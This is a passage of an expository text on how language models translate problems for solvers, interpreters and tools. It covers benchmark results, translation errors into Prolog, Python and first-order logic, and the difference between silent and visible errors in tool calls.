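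| Task | Reasoning in text | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example | Python, no example | Python, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9 | 64.6 | 96.8 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 | – | – | – |

A solver raised GPT-4o's score from 8.9% to 62.1% on hard logic grids but lowered it from 81.8% to 27.4% on entailment. The grid result used Python with a worked example, while the entailment result used Prolog without one. With Prolog and no example on both tasks, the solver still helped on hard grids and hurt on entailment. The entailment loss was the same, but the grid score rose only from 8.9% to 15.0%, so most of the larger gain depended on the example.

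The example probably helped in two ways. ZebraLogic's clues contain strange machine-made phrases, such as "the person who loves the spaghetti eater" for the person who eats spaghetti. A worked puzzle in the same style shows the model how to read such phrases, so the format is no longer unfamiliar. It also shows the model how to leave the reasoning to the solver, by copying each sentence of the problem into the program as a comment and writing the corresponding constraint underneath.

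Without an example, GPT-4o often did part of the reasoning itself and gave the tool only the last step. In one problem, Carmen has X dollars, Samantha has 25 more than Carmen, Daisy has 50 more than Samantha, and together they have 400. The answer is 100. GPT-4o wrote a Prolog program that computed (400 − 75) / 3, or about 108.33, because it had added up the differences before writing the program and left out one of the 25s. With the example, it wrote one equation for each sentence, and the solver could do the rest.

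### What retries repaired

When a program had a syntax error, He and Wang returned the error message to the model and asked for a new version, allowing up to ten attempts. This helped more in Prolog, which GPT-4o writes less fluently than Python. On GSM-Hard, its Prolog score without an example rose from 49% with one attempt to 63% with two and 71% with ten, though after ten attempts it still had no program that could run for 80 of the 1,319 problems. Its Python score rose only from 75% to 76%, since most programs ran the first time.

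On 160 medium-sized logic grids, retries did not improve the results of GPT-4o's Prolog programs. Without an example, the score was 43% whether the model had one attempt or ten. A clue translated backwards causes no syntax error, so it never triggers a retry. Adding an example raised the score to 83%.

The tool can also fail. With Prolog, accuracy on four-house puzzles fell from 70% with five features to zero with six because the search ran out of memory. We earlier set the computation step's success probability to 1, which is right for adding two numbers. For a large search, that probability depends on how the model writes the problem, because a logically correct program can be too inefficient to run.

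### What the solver has to be told

The entailment questions went wrong for another reason. In one, the model gets 25 statements and has to say which measurement is best expressed in light-years. One statement is that stars are light-years apart, and another is that light-years are a unit of distance. When GPT-4o reasoned in text, it combined the two and answered "the distance between stars".

When GPT-4o wrote Prolog instead, it turned all 25 statements into facts, including that stars are located light-years apart. But nothing in the program connected being located apart with having a distance between them, because the connection is so obvious that nobody had written it down. To get any answer, GPT-4o added a rule that looked for a measure of "how far an object moves", a phrase from an unrelated statement about travel. Applying that rule correctly gives "distance moved", which is the wrong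 answer.

He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs little implicit reasoning but involves a large search. The reason is clearer if one compares two probabilities. A model working alone succeeds with probability r × qⁿ. With a solver, it succeeds with probability t × u, where t is the chance that the translation is complete and correct, and u is the chance that everything after the translation goes right, including the run itself. The solver helps when

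t × u > r × qⁿ

Translating is usually harder than reading, so t tends to be lower than r. A model that reasons in text can bring in common knowledge whenever it needs it, but a translation has to contain every fact the solver will use, including those a human reader wouldn't think to mention.

A hard logic grid gives all the necessary facts in its clues but requires an enormous search, so t can be high while qⁿ is tiny. The circuit puzzle is an extreme case of this. An entailment question takes only a few steps, which keeps qⁿ high, but t is low because so much is unstated. Ordinary word problems are in between, and GPT-4o did better on GSM8K in text (94.6%) than in Python (87.7%).

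Whether a problem is better solved in text or with code can depend on the model. CodeLlama-13B, which was much weaker at reasoning in text, solved 22.1% of GSM8K in text and 38.9% with Python. Even with Python, GPT-4o scored lower on problems with larger numbers, solving 75.7% of GSM-Hard. The first program-aided experiments found a similar drop.

### The same puzzles with newer models

Large models can now solve most ZebraLogic puzzles without a solver, so on these puzzles a solver mainly helps small models match large ones. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard lists a large Qwen3 reasoning model at 97.3%. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a best solver-based result of 97.9% with Devstral Small 2, an open model about a tenth of the size.

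The gap between models with and without a solver reappears on larger puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues made 400 new puzzles with up to eight houses and ten features, which allow as many as 10⁴⁶ arrangements. Without a solver, none of the open models they tested solved more than 1.25%. With a solver, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 84.75%. Alone it solved none, partly because it reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer. A higher limit or a stronger model would presumably improve that score.

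A low token limit can also hide the benefit of a solver. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b and the solver together solved only 8% of the largest standard puzzles in a single pass. With a higher limit, they solved 86% of much larger puzzles. The model evidently needs tokens for reasoning even when it only has to translate the puzzle for the solver.

How the model has to express the problem greatly affects the result. Skaisgiris and colleagues gave it a set of functions that match the eight kinds of clue in these puzzles, so that "directly left of" becomes a single function call. Two other systems, which also use exact solvers but ask the model to write in a more general notation, did worse with the same model, solving 40.5% and 36.5% of the large puzzles. However, the tool with matching functions fits only one kind of puzzle and has no function for a clue outside those eight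 kinds.

Their system can also catch some bad translations, because every puzzle has exactly one solution. If the solver finds none, the translation contains a condition that is too strict, and if it finds several, the translation is missing something. In either case the model gets a message and revises its work. With gpt-oss-20b this raised the score on the large puzzles from 75.25% to 84.75%. The check misses wrong translations that happen to have exactly one solution, and most real problems don't come with a guarantee of a single answer.

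The benefit of using a solver can disappear when the clues are written in an unfamiliar style. *The Bicameral Model* paired a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) with Z3, a widely used solver. When ZebraLogic's clue style was left out of training, the system solved 81.1% of a separate set of logic grids but only 10.3% of ZebraLogic, with the same solver. Larger models would probably cope better with a new style.

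## Does the model translate an unfamiliar problem correctly for the tool?

Current models usually write programs and formulas that run, but these do not always represent the problem correctly. When researchers changed only the numbers in school mathematics problems, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's programs that gave the right answer fell from 95% to 80%, although faulty reference answers may explain part of the drop. In tests with models from 2024, negating one premise of a logic problem lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points on average, whether the model reasoned in words or passed the problem to a theorem prover.

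### Errors with and without a warning

As the base-9 sums showed, a tool can compute correctly and still return a wrong answer. Suppose a teacher needs pens for 30 pupils and the shop sells them in packs of 12. The answer is 3 packs, because 2 packs hold only 24 pens. Here are four lines of Python that a model might write:

| Line of Python | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `math.ceil(30 / 12)` | Divides and rounds up | 3 |
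| `30 / 12` | Divides | 2.5 |
| `30 // 12` | Divides and rounds down | 2 |
| `math.ceil(30 / 12` | Nothing, because a bracket is missing | Error message |

The second and third lines run correctly, but neither answers the teacher's question.

The missing bracket is a visible error because it stops the translation from running. The system gets an error message and can prompt the model for a new version. Rounding down is a silent error because the program still runs and returns 2, a plausible but wrong answer, with no sign that anything failed.

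Silent errors also occur with more powerful tools. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines programs that models write for combinatorial problems, which ask for a valid or best arrangement among very many possibilities. When the models are given an ordinary prompt, the paper traces practically every wrong solution to how the model stated the problem, since the solvers themselves are sound. The solver may return an arrangement that breaks the rules if the model leaves out a constraint, or miss the best arrangement if the model adds a constraint that the problem doesn't contain.

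The earlier condition for when a solver helps used t for the chance that a translation is complete and correct. This chance has two parts:

t = e × m

Here e is the chance that the translation runs, and m is the chance that it has the right meaning if it runs. Sending error messages back to the model mainly raises e. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier systems mostly fixed syntax errors this way, while errors of meaning remained common.

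### Changing only the numbers

A correct program for a word problem stays correct when the numbers change, as long as the new numbers go in the right places. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to test translation. The test set has 1,121 problems from GSM8K with 6,701 variants, and 268 from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 1,513 variants. The variants differ from the originals only in their numbers. Six models answered the problems in two ways, by reasoning in words and by writing a Python program for an interpreter to run.

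The accuracy gap is the share of right answers on the originals minus the share on the variants. A gap of zero would mean that new numbers make no difference. Here are the results for the three reasoning models, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Model and problem set | Words: original → changed | Gap | Programs: original → changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, GSM8K | 97.3 → 72.6 | 24.7 | 94.6 → 80.1 | 14.5 |
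| GPT-OSS-120B, MATH | 99.9 → 71.8 | 28.2 | 93.7 → 64.3 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GSM8K | 97.0 → 73.8 | 23.2 | 96.8 → 77.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, MATH | 99.6 → 67.6 | 31.9 | 96.3 → 66.5 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7 → 69.0 | 24.7 | 70.0 → 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 89.8 → 45.2 | 44.6 | 47.5 → 36.6 | 10.9 |

On GSM8K, programs reduced GPT-OSS-120B's gap by about ten points and raised its accuracy on the changed problems. On MATH, its accuracy on the changed problems was 7.5 points lower with programs than with step-by-step reasoning. This was the only one of the twelve combinations of model and problem set in which the gap was larger with programs.

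A smaller gap between original and changed problems can also come from lower accuracy on the originals. Qwen3-8B's gap on MATH fell from 44.6 points when it reasoned in words to 10.9 when it wrote programs, because its programs were wrong on more than half of the originals. On the changed problems, which matter more to a user, it was more accurate in words on both sets.

Changing only the numbers is a very mild distribution shift, because the wording and notation stay the same, so it is surprising that the programs lost so much accuracy. The interpreter does the arithmetic, so the cause should lie in what the model wrote or in how the researchers marked it.

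### Rounding, and programs that fail every time

Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of error in the programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Some skipped a step or had faulty logic. Others rounded wrongly, or failed to round, when the problem asked for something like the minimum number of books.

Changing the numbers can expose a rounding error. In the pens example, `24 / 12` correctly gives 2 packs for 24 pupils, but the same program gives 2.5 packs for 30. The program was always a wrong translation of the question, and the fault didn't show with 24 pupils only because 24 is a multiple of 12.

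Rounding seems to explain about half of the 14-point gap on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models. Rounding answers automatically during marking raised the accuracy of its programs on the GSM8K variants from 69% to 76%. This estimate assumes that rounding would not have changed its score on the originals. On MATH, automatic rounding added less than one point, probably because many of the correct answers are fractions.

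The researchers then tried to fix this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B further on correct programs for GSM8K problems. One version of the training kept the names and numbers in the problems. The other replaced them with labelled placeholders such as `alice_books`, which should have pushed the models towards the general method.

Both versions raised Llama's accuracy by about five points on originals and on variants, so the gap between originals and variants barely moved, from 14.4 to 13.7 points. Training did change the pattern of errors. The number of problems Llama got wrong in the original and in every variant rose from 20 to 48, and for Mistral it rose from 158 to about 204.

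Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models "learn to fail the same way". They looked closely at 20 of these consistent failures. In some, the model repeated one mistake in every variant, and in others it switched among a few mistakes. So a model that uses the same method on every version of a problem may still be using the wrong one. Consistent failure also limits what a system can gain by voting among several translations.

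### How much of the gap is real?

About 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have wrong reference answers, because an automatic process produced them. A perfect solver would therefore appear to have a gap of about 8 points on the first set and 17 on the second.

We can roughly correct the scores by assuming that a model never matches a wrong reference answer. GPT-OSS-120B's programs would then be right on about 87% (80.1 / 0.92) of the GSM8K variants with correct reference answers, which would roughly halve the gap, from 14.5 points to about 7.5. On MATH, the gap would fall from 29.4 points to about 16 for programs and from 28.2 to about 13.5 for words.

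The true correction may be smaller, since Zhou and colleagues report that removing the faulty examples changed the gaps only modestly. This could happen if the models often gave the same wrong answer as the reference, for example by leaving a fraction unrounded. The correction also doesn't remove programs' advantage on GSM8K, because the faulty reference answers were the same for both methods.

The token limits are harder to correct for. Reasoning models had at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and the others had 512. In the logic-grid tests described earlier, a limit of about 4,000 tokens was enough to hide most of a solver's benefit. Working out awkward numbers in words takes more tokens, so a tight limit could widen the gap for words and make programs look better by comparison. It could also explain why Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the original GSM8K problems in words but only 70% with programs,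 since it may have run out of tokens before it finished writing some of the programs.

A newer paper, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), found much smaller drops in accuracy. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, which changes both the names and the numbers in GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% when the model reasoned in words, from 97.2% to 95.5% when it wrote a single program, and from 96.4% to 95.0% when it wrote and ran code one step at a time. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Haiku may have seen these problems in training, and Kutakh tested only one model, so it is unclear how much a better model explains the smaller drops and how much a cleaner or more familiar test does.

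For this kind of problem, the interpreter no longer adds much, because the model can do the arithmetic without it. Using the interpreter can even make the model repeat a mistake. In one problem, Mike gets two five-page letters a week from each of three pen pals and answers each letter with one of the same length. At six minutes a page, he spends 3 hours a week writing. With stepwise code, Haiku answered 6 all eight times it saw the original version, apparently because it counted the letters Mike receives as well as those he writes. It was right every time when it reasoned in words or wrote a single program.

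Kutakh also describes a problem that all three methods failed every time, and attributes the failures to the model misunderstanding the problem. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers are 12 inches wide, with 1.5 feet between them. She already has 17, and each new one costs $6. The reference answer is $342, and Haiku kept answering about $162.

The reference answer is wrong because it divides 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. Haiku's answer fits a calculation that allows 2.5 feet for each flower and its gap, which gives 44 flowers. But the last flower needs no gap after it, so 45 fit exactly, with 45 feet of flowers and 66 feet of gaps. Pat needs 28 more flowers, which cost $168. Haiku's answer was off by one flower and the reference by 29. At accuracies above 95%, a few faulty references like this can make up a large share of the remaining errors.

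### From a sentence to a formula

Errors of meaning are easier to see in logic, where a translation is often a single line. First-order logic is a formal language with symbols for things, their properties and the relations between them. It also has symbols for "for all" (∀), "there is" (∃), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

Take the premise "If a person leaves late, they will not miss their train", together with the fact that James left late. Does it follow that James doesn't miss his train? It does, however odd the premise may sound. A theorem prover answers yes if it can derive the conclusion and no if it can't. Here is what happens with five translations of the premise:

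| Translation | In words | Prover's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x (LeaveLate(x) → ¬MissTrain(x)) | Everyone who leaves late catches the train | Yes (right) |
| ∀x (LeaveLate(x) → ¬MissTrain(x) | None, because a bracket is missing | Error message |
| ∀x (LeaveLate(x) → MissTrain(x)) | Everyone who leaves late misses the train | No (wrong) |
| ∀x (¬MissTrain(x) → LeaveLate(x)) | Everyone who catches the train left late | No (wrong) |
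| ∀x (LeaveLate(x) ∧ ¬MissTrain(x)) | Everyone leaves late and catches the train | Yes (right) |

The third translation drops the "not" and the fourth reverses the direction of the rule. The prover reasons correctly from each and gives the wrong answer without a warning.

The last translation is also wrong, because it means that everybody left late. It happens to give the right answer about James, but it would also "prove" that Anna left late, even if the problem contained nothing about when she left. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), lists this as a known weakness of judging translations by their final answers. Accuracy among the translations that run can therefore overstate m, the chance that such a translation has the right meaning.

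People make the same translation mistakes as models. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies translation errors into types such as a wrong connective, a wrong negation and a reversed direction, based partly on a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students of logic. When a model translates several statements together, it can also invent a statement, leave one out or contradict itself.

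### Irrelevant sentences and negated premises

Irrelevant information can hurt models that translate problems into programs more than changed numbers do. Kutakh quotes results from GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark, in which irrelevant information lowered accuracy by 41% to 44% for models that wrote programs and by 32% to 39% for models that reasoned in words. When the numbers were changed instead, the models that wrote programs lost slightly less accuracy than those that reasoned in words.

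*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) tested this more systematically in logic. The researchers started with 520 yes-or-no questions about everyday situations, each requiring one of nine standard rules of inference, and changed the questions in two ways.

The first was to add noise at the beginning, meaning sentences that don't affect the answer. Some came from Wikipedia, some were logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", and some were tautologies such as "True is not false".

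The second change negated a premise so that it contradicted common sense and reversed the right answer. For example, a problem might state that all men are immortal. The researchers did this for 160 questions and also combined it with each kind of noise, for a total of seven changed versions of the test.

Seven models from 2024 took part. Each reasoned in words and also translated the problems into first-order logic for Vampire, a theorem prover. If a formula didn't run, the system guessed yes or no at random. Here are the percentages of right answers for two of the strongest models, with step-by-step reasoning for "words":

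| Version of the problem | GPT-4o-mini, words | GPT-4o-mini, prover | Llama-3.1-70B, words | Llama-3.1-70B, prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 84 | 78 | 77 |
| Wikipedia sentences added | 80 | 82 | 75 | 72 |
| Logical sentences added | 81 | 73 | 76 | 73 |
| Tautologies added | 82 | 79 | 76 | 71 |
| Premise negated | 68 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Negated, with Wikipedia sentences | 63 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
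| Negated, with logical sentences | 68 | 56 | 66 | 61 |
| Negated, with tautologies | 64 | 56 | 73 | 56 |

Noise hurt translation more than it hurt reasoning in words. Across all seven models, accuracy when reasoning in words stayed at 73% to 74% on average, while translation lost 4 to 11 points. Wikipedia sentences hurt least, because the models mostly left them out of their formulas. The logical sentences and tautologies look like premises, and the models tried to translate them. Adding more logical sentences lowered accuracy further, but adding more tautologies didn't.

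Most of this damage was visible because the formulas failed to run. When the researchers added logical sentences, the share of GPT-4o-mini's formulas that could run fell from 98% to 74%. Of those that did run, 80% still led to the right answer. When the added sentences were tautologies, a common fault was using a symbol for "true" or "false" that the notation didn't include.

The random guesses therefore make noise look more harmful than it needs to be. If the system had instead used GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in words whenever a formula failed to run, its score with logical sentences would have been about 0.74 × 80 + 0.26 × 81, or 80%, which is close to its score without noise. This assumes the failed questions were no harder than the others. A system can easily handle a visible error if it has another way to answer.

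Negated premises had the opposite effect. 99% of GPT-4o-mini's formulas ran, but its accuracy fell from 84% to 64%, so almost all the new errors came from formulas that ran and gave wrong answers. The models evidently had trouble putting the added "not" into the formula. A fallback can't catch these errors because a formula that runs doesn't trigger it.

Falling back to reasoning in words would have the same weakness, since negated premises lower scores by an average of 12 to 13 points with either method. This suggests that errors often start when the model reads the premise, before it writes anything formal. As with the base-9 sums, the model may be following a familiar pattern instead of the problem as written.

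The size of this drop is uncertain for two reasons. Always answering "no" would have scored 65% on the original test, where "no" was correct for 340 of the 520 questions, but 50% on the negated version, where yes and no were equally common. Any model that leans towards "no" would lose points from that change alone. The negated version also has only 160 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about seven points.

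### The choice of notation

The formal language that the tool requires also affects how well a model translates. Hoppe and colleagues compared three ways of writing the same logic. The train premise looks like this in each of them:

| Notation | The premise |
|---|---|
| Textbook logic | ∀x (LeaveLate(x) → ¬MissTrain(x)) |
| Textbook logic with marked variables | ∀?x (LeaveLate(?x) → ¬MissTrain(?x)) |
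| TPTP, a standard format for theorem provers | ![X] : (leaveLate(X) => ~missTrain(X)) |

A program could convert any of these into the others without loss, yet Llama-3.1-70B scored 12 points higher on the original questions with TPTP than with textbook logic. For GPT-4o-mini, a negated premise lowered the score by 20 points in textbook logic and 12 in TPTP. The gap between those two drops is only about 13 questions, so it could be partly chance.

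When the problems included extra logical sentences, GPT-4o-mini's TPTP formulas ran less often than its formulas in textbook logic (52% against 74%). A notation that reduces silent errors can therefore increase visible ones, and no notation was best for every model.

The differences are larger between languages that work in different ways. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) compares first-order logic with a notation for satisfiability solvers, which look for values that meet every constraint. On LogicalDeduction, which asks for the order of a few objects, the satisfiability notation led to 90% correct answers and first-order logic to 42%. On ProofWriter, which asks what follows from a list of facts and rules, first-order logic led to 95.5% and the satisfiability notation to 68.3%. The best language seems to be the one whose basic statements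 most resemble those in the problem.

Some languages also make distinctions that English leaves vague. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) found that models confuse the two kinds of negation in answer set programming, a language for stating rules. `-train` means that no train is coming, while `not train` means only that the system has no proof that one is. A rule for when people can cross the tracks will run with either, but with `not train` it lets them cross even when nobody has checked for a train.

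In the same comparison, first-order logic did best overall, and Pyke, a rule engine for Python, did worst. Models have probably seen far more textbook logic than Pyke in training. So a problem written in ordinary English can still involve an unfamiliar format if the tool accepts only a rare language. Whitespace and the other esoteric programming languages are extreme examples of rare languages.

### What error messages repaired

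Hoppe and colleagues also let the models correct their formulas up to three times. The feedback was either a general notice that the formula contained an error or a specific message from the parser, the program that checks whether a formula follows the grammar.

The messages helped the model fix the grammar of its formulas but not their meaning. With Wikipedia sentences added, specific messages increased the share of Llama-3.1-70B's formulas that ran, from 78% to 97%, but its accuracy fell from 72% to 70%. With negated premises and logical sentences together, the share that ran rose from 73% to 88%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

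These figures imply that the repaired formulas did no better than the random guesses they replaced. This is because a parser can detect a missing bracket or an unexpected symbol but has no access to the original problem. A model can therefore get a formula past the parser by deleting the clause that caused the error, even if the clause was needed. He and Wang's logic grids had the same limit, as up to ten attempts did not correct clues that the model had translated backwards.

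The researchers also tried to catch errors of meaning, using three simple warning signs. The first was a property or person that appeared in the question but not in the premises. For example, if the question uses `MissesTrain` and the premises use `MissTrain`, the prover can't connect them. The second was a pair of suspiciously similar names, and the third was a property that took a different number of arguments in different places.

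On the unchanged problems, GPT-4o-mini's formulas triggered 161 warnings, and one round of corrections fixed 54 of them. The warnings did not consistently improve accuracy. They detect formulas that don't fit together, so they miss errors such as an omitted "not", which doesn't cause a mismatch.

### Results from newer models

Translation has improved much since these tests. In 2023, a third of GPT-4's formulas for the law school admission questions ran. Ni and colleagues tested several newer models on these questions. They had each model translate every question ten times, discarded translations that led to no answer or more than one, and took a vote among the rest. With Kimi-K2.5, an open model from 2026, this produced a usable translation for 99% of the questions, and 96% of the resulting answers were right.

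Newer models are also better at answering in words, so the advantage of translation depends on the model:

| Model | Words | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

For Kimi-K2.5, the solver makes no real difference to accuracy on these questions. Using it still produces a formal statement of the problem that someone can inspect, which may be useful. The questions are in careful English and have been public for years, so the results don't show how well Kimi would translate an unfamiliar notation.

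Some of the poor results in earlier research came from faulty reference formulas. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate single sentences into first-order logic using a given list of symbols. A solver checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference. On sentences from a logic course, o3-mini matched the reference 94% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 84%. On sentences from FOLIO, the figures were 80% and 73%.

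The researchers then examined 302 FOLIO sentences that both models had consistently failed on, and found that the reference was wrong for 93 of them. The reference formula for "Some musicians love music", for example, was ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)). This means that something exists that loves music if it is a musician. Any chair makes it true, because a chair is not a musician. o3-mini had correctly written "and" instead of "if … then".

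A later manual audit of 275 FOLIO entries, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), found many more errors. Formulas were wrong in 42.5% of the entries, with errors of meaning in 32% and errors of syntax in 10.5%. Experts had written these formulas, which shows that people also easily miss silent errors.

Correcting the references raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, from 50.9% to 74.2%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 48.4% to 61.5%. About 18% of the entries contained ambiguous sentences, for which more than one formula is defensible, and the original formula was also wrong in most of these entries. Without the ambiguous entries, Gemma reached 82.7%, so it still mistranslated about one in six clear sentences.

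Models do worse on less tidy material. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for AI agents, reports that translations usually have the correct syntax but much less often have the correct meaning, and that no study has brought errors of meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal texts for a solver. Claude did best, but about a quarter of its translations had errors, mostly visible ones from mixing up types of object. The models also added assumptions that the texts didn't contain, such as obligations that continue after a contract ends. The solver gives no sign of these errors because it treats an invented premise like any other.

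Rewording a problem can change its translation. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) gave two models mathematical statements in several wordings with nearly the same meaning. The wording affected both whether the translations were valid and how closely they matched a reference. The second result is weaker evidence because the researchers measured the match with BLEU, which scores overlapping text. Two equivalent formulas can get a low score if they use different symbols.

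None of these newer studies repeats the test with negated premises and irrelevant sentences. Recent models are much better at solving disguised planning problems, so they would probably do better on that test too, but we don't know by how much.

### Choosing the vocabulary

The best recent results on single sentences come from tests that supply the vocabulary. The model is given the definition that `Passed(x, y)` means x passed y, and only has to put the symbols together. Someone with an unfamiliar problem usually has no such list, so the model also has to choose the symbols.

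The survey by Brunello and colleagues includes the example sentence "Every student passed some exam". A model could correctly translate it using either `Passed(x, y)`, for a student and an exam, or a single property, `PassedSomeExam(x)`. But if the next sentence says that anyone who passed the logic exam gets a certificate, the second version is useless because it can't specify a particular exam.

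The two choices can also clash if a model translates one page of a document with `Passed(x, y)` and the next with `PassedSomeExam(x)`. Each formula may be right by itself, but the prover will treat them as unrelated and miss conclusions that any reader would draw, much as GPT-4o's solver did on the entailment questions. Brunello and colleagues found no study that directly measures how well models choose a vocabulary, so the strong scores on single sentences don't cover this step, which is harder on an unfamiliar problem.

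## Does the model call the tool properly and accept its result?

A model can understand a problem and still use a tool badly. In tests on 21 models, misleading tool names and descriptions lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and error messages from the tool lowered it by about 30. Four open mathematics models sometimes gave wrong answers even after the tool had returned the right result, and these cases made up at least 15% of their errors on every test.

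### What the model sees of a tool

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a name, documentation, a list of parameters (the inputs it expects) and the program that runs when the model calls it. The system puts the first three into the prompt as text, but the model never sees the program. To use the tool, the model writes a call with the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The system then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues writing.

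Suppose the base-9 system has a tool called `add`, which takes two numerals and the base they are in. A user asks for 27 + 62 in base 9, which is 100. Here are five calls that a model might write:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `add(a="27", b="62", base=9)` | 100 (right) |
| `sum(a="27", b="62", base=9)` | Error: no such tool |
| `add(a="27", b="62")` | Error: base is missing |
| `add(a="27", b="62", base=10)` | 89 (wrong) |
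| `add(a="25", b="56", base=9)` | 82 (wrong) |

In the last call, the model converted the numerals to decimal, although the tool takes them in base 9. As with translation, some errors are visible (a wrong tool name or a missing parameter) and others are silent (a wrong value).

### New names for old tools

Renaming actions can ruin a narrowly trained model's performance. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested AgentLM-7B, a small model trained on recorded examples of agents at work, in a simulated online store with two actions called `search` and `click`. When they renamed these actions `find` and `press`, the model's average score fell from 78.9 to 5.5, but with neutral labels in the style of `function_01` it still scored 75.7. When they swapped the original names between the two actions, it scored zero.

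The likely cause is that training gives such models no reason to read a tool's description. If the tool has the same name throughout training, a model that only recognises the name will make the same calls and earn the same reward as one that reads the description.

Newer general models are much less sensitive to names. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, on 300 requests taken from dialogues. Renaming or reordering the parameters lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about two requests. Outdated examples and similar changes in the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and adding one extra tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7 points.

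Names matter more when the wrong tool has a familiar one. Tajdini and colleagues added a cheaper version of the correct tool under a new name and had the user ask for a cost-effective option. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 24.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, an older small model, but only from 84.2% to 83.1% for Qwen3.5-4B. When the user asked the model to describe the available tools without stating a preference, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell to 55.3%. That test is harsh, because picking the more expensive tool is hardly a mistake if the user didn't ask for a cheap one.

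### Missing documentation and missing details

People often connect models to tools with poor documentation, such as a company's internal software. To imitate this, Hallinan and colleagues took 150 simple tasks, like finding the area of a polygon, and gave the tools meaningless names. In one version they kept the description of each tool but removed all information about its parameters. GPT-5 scored 95% with full documentation but 0% in this version, because it kept calling the tools without any inputs.

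Most of this loss was recoverable. GPT-5 attempted each task, then a language model read what had happened and rewrote the documentation. After an average of fewer than three rounds, and without seeing the right answers, GPT-5 scored 86%. When it started with neither descriptions nor parameter information, it reached 80%.

Learning from use works well here because the tools are simple and predictable, so what the model learns from a failed call reliably applies to the next one. The same method was less dependable with a set of specialised search engines, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9% in one version of the test but only from 21.8% to 22.1% in another.

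Sometimes the user's request is incomplete. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for a translation of "my name" without giving the name. A model may send the words "my name" to the translation tool, which translates them correctly. About a third of the test's 1,749 requests lack a necessary detail. When they asked the models directly whether they had enough information, GPT-4o recognised the gap in 18% of these requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 42%. In another third, a necessary tool was missing. GPT-4o noticed this 6% of the time and Claude 70%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones probably do better.

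### Valid calls with wrong values

Software can check a call against the tool's schema before running it. A schema formally describes a tool's parameters, including which are required and what type of value each takes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a schema validator, which tests whether the tool exists and whether the call has the required fields and structure.

After the tools changed, Qwen3.5-9B made 169 wrong calls across two sets of requests, and 33 of them, about one in five, passed the validator. Some of the 33 may have been acceptable, since the marking treated "regular season" and "regular_season" as different values. On requests that the model had answered correctly before the changes, the validator flagged 65 of 67 failures. Sending the validator's error messages back to the model for one correction raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one set and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the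 other.

Unfamiliar formats make wrong values more likely. Suppose a tool that used to take temperatures in Celsius now takes them in Fahrenheit. To enter 20 °C, the model has to write 68. If it writes 20, the schema accepts it because 20 is a number.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests changes of this kind on 400 requests. A method that made models attend to the tool's current schema reduced wrong tool choices by 14 to 16 percentage points and badly formed calls by about 9. But it reduced wrong values by less than one point, and unit conversions were the hardest case. The schema tells the model which unit the tool expects, but the model still has to convert the value. A computing tool could do the conversion if the model called it.

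### Training on faulty tools

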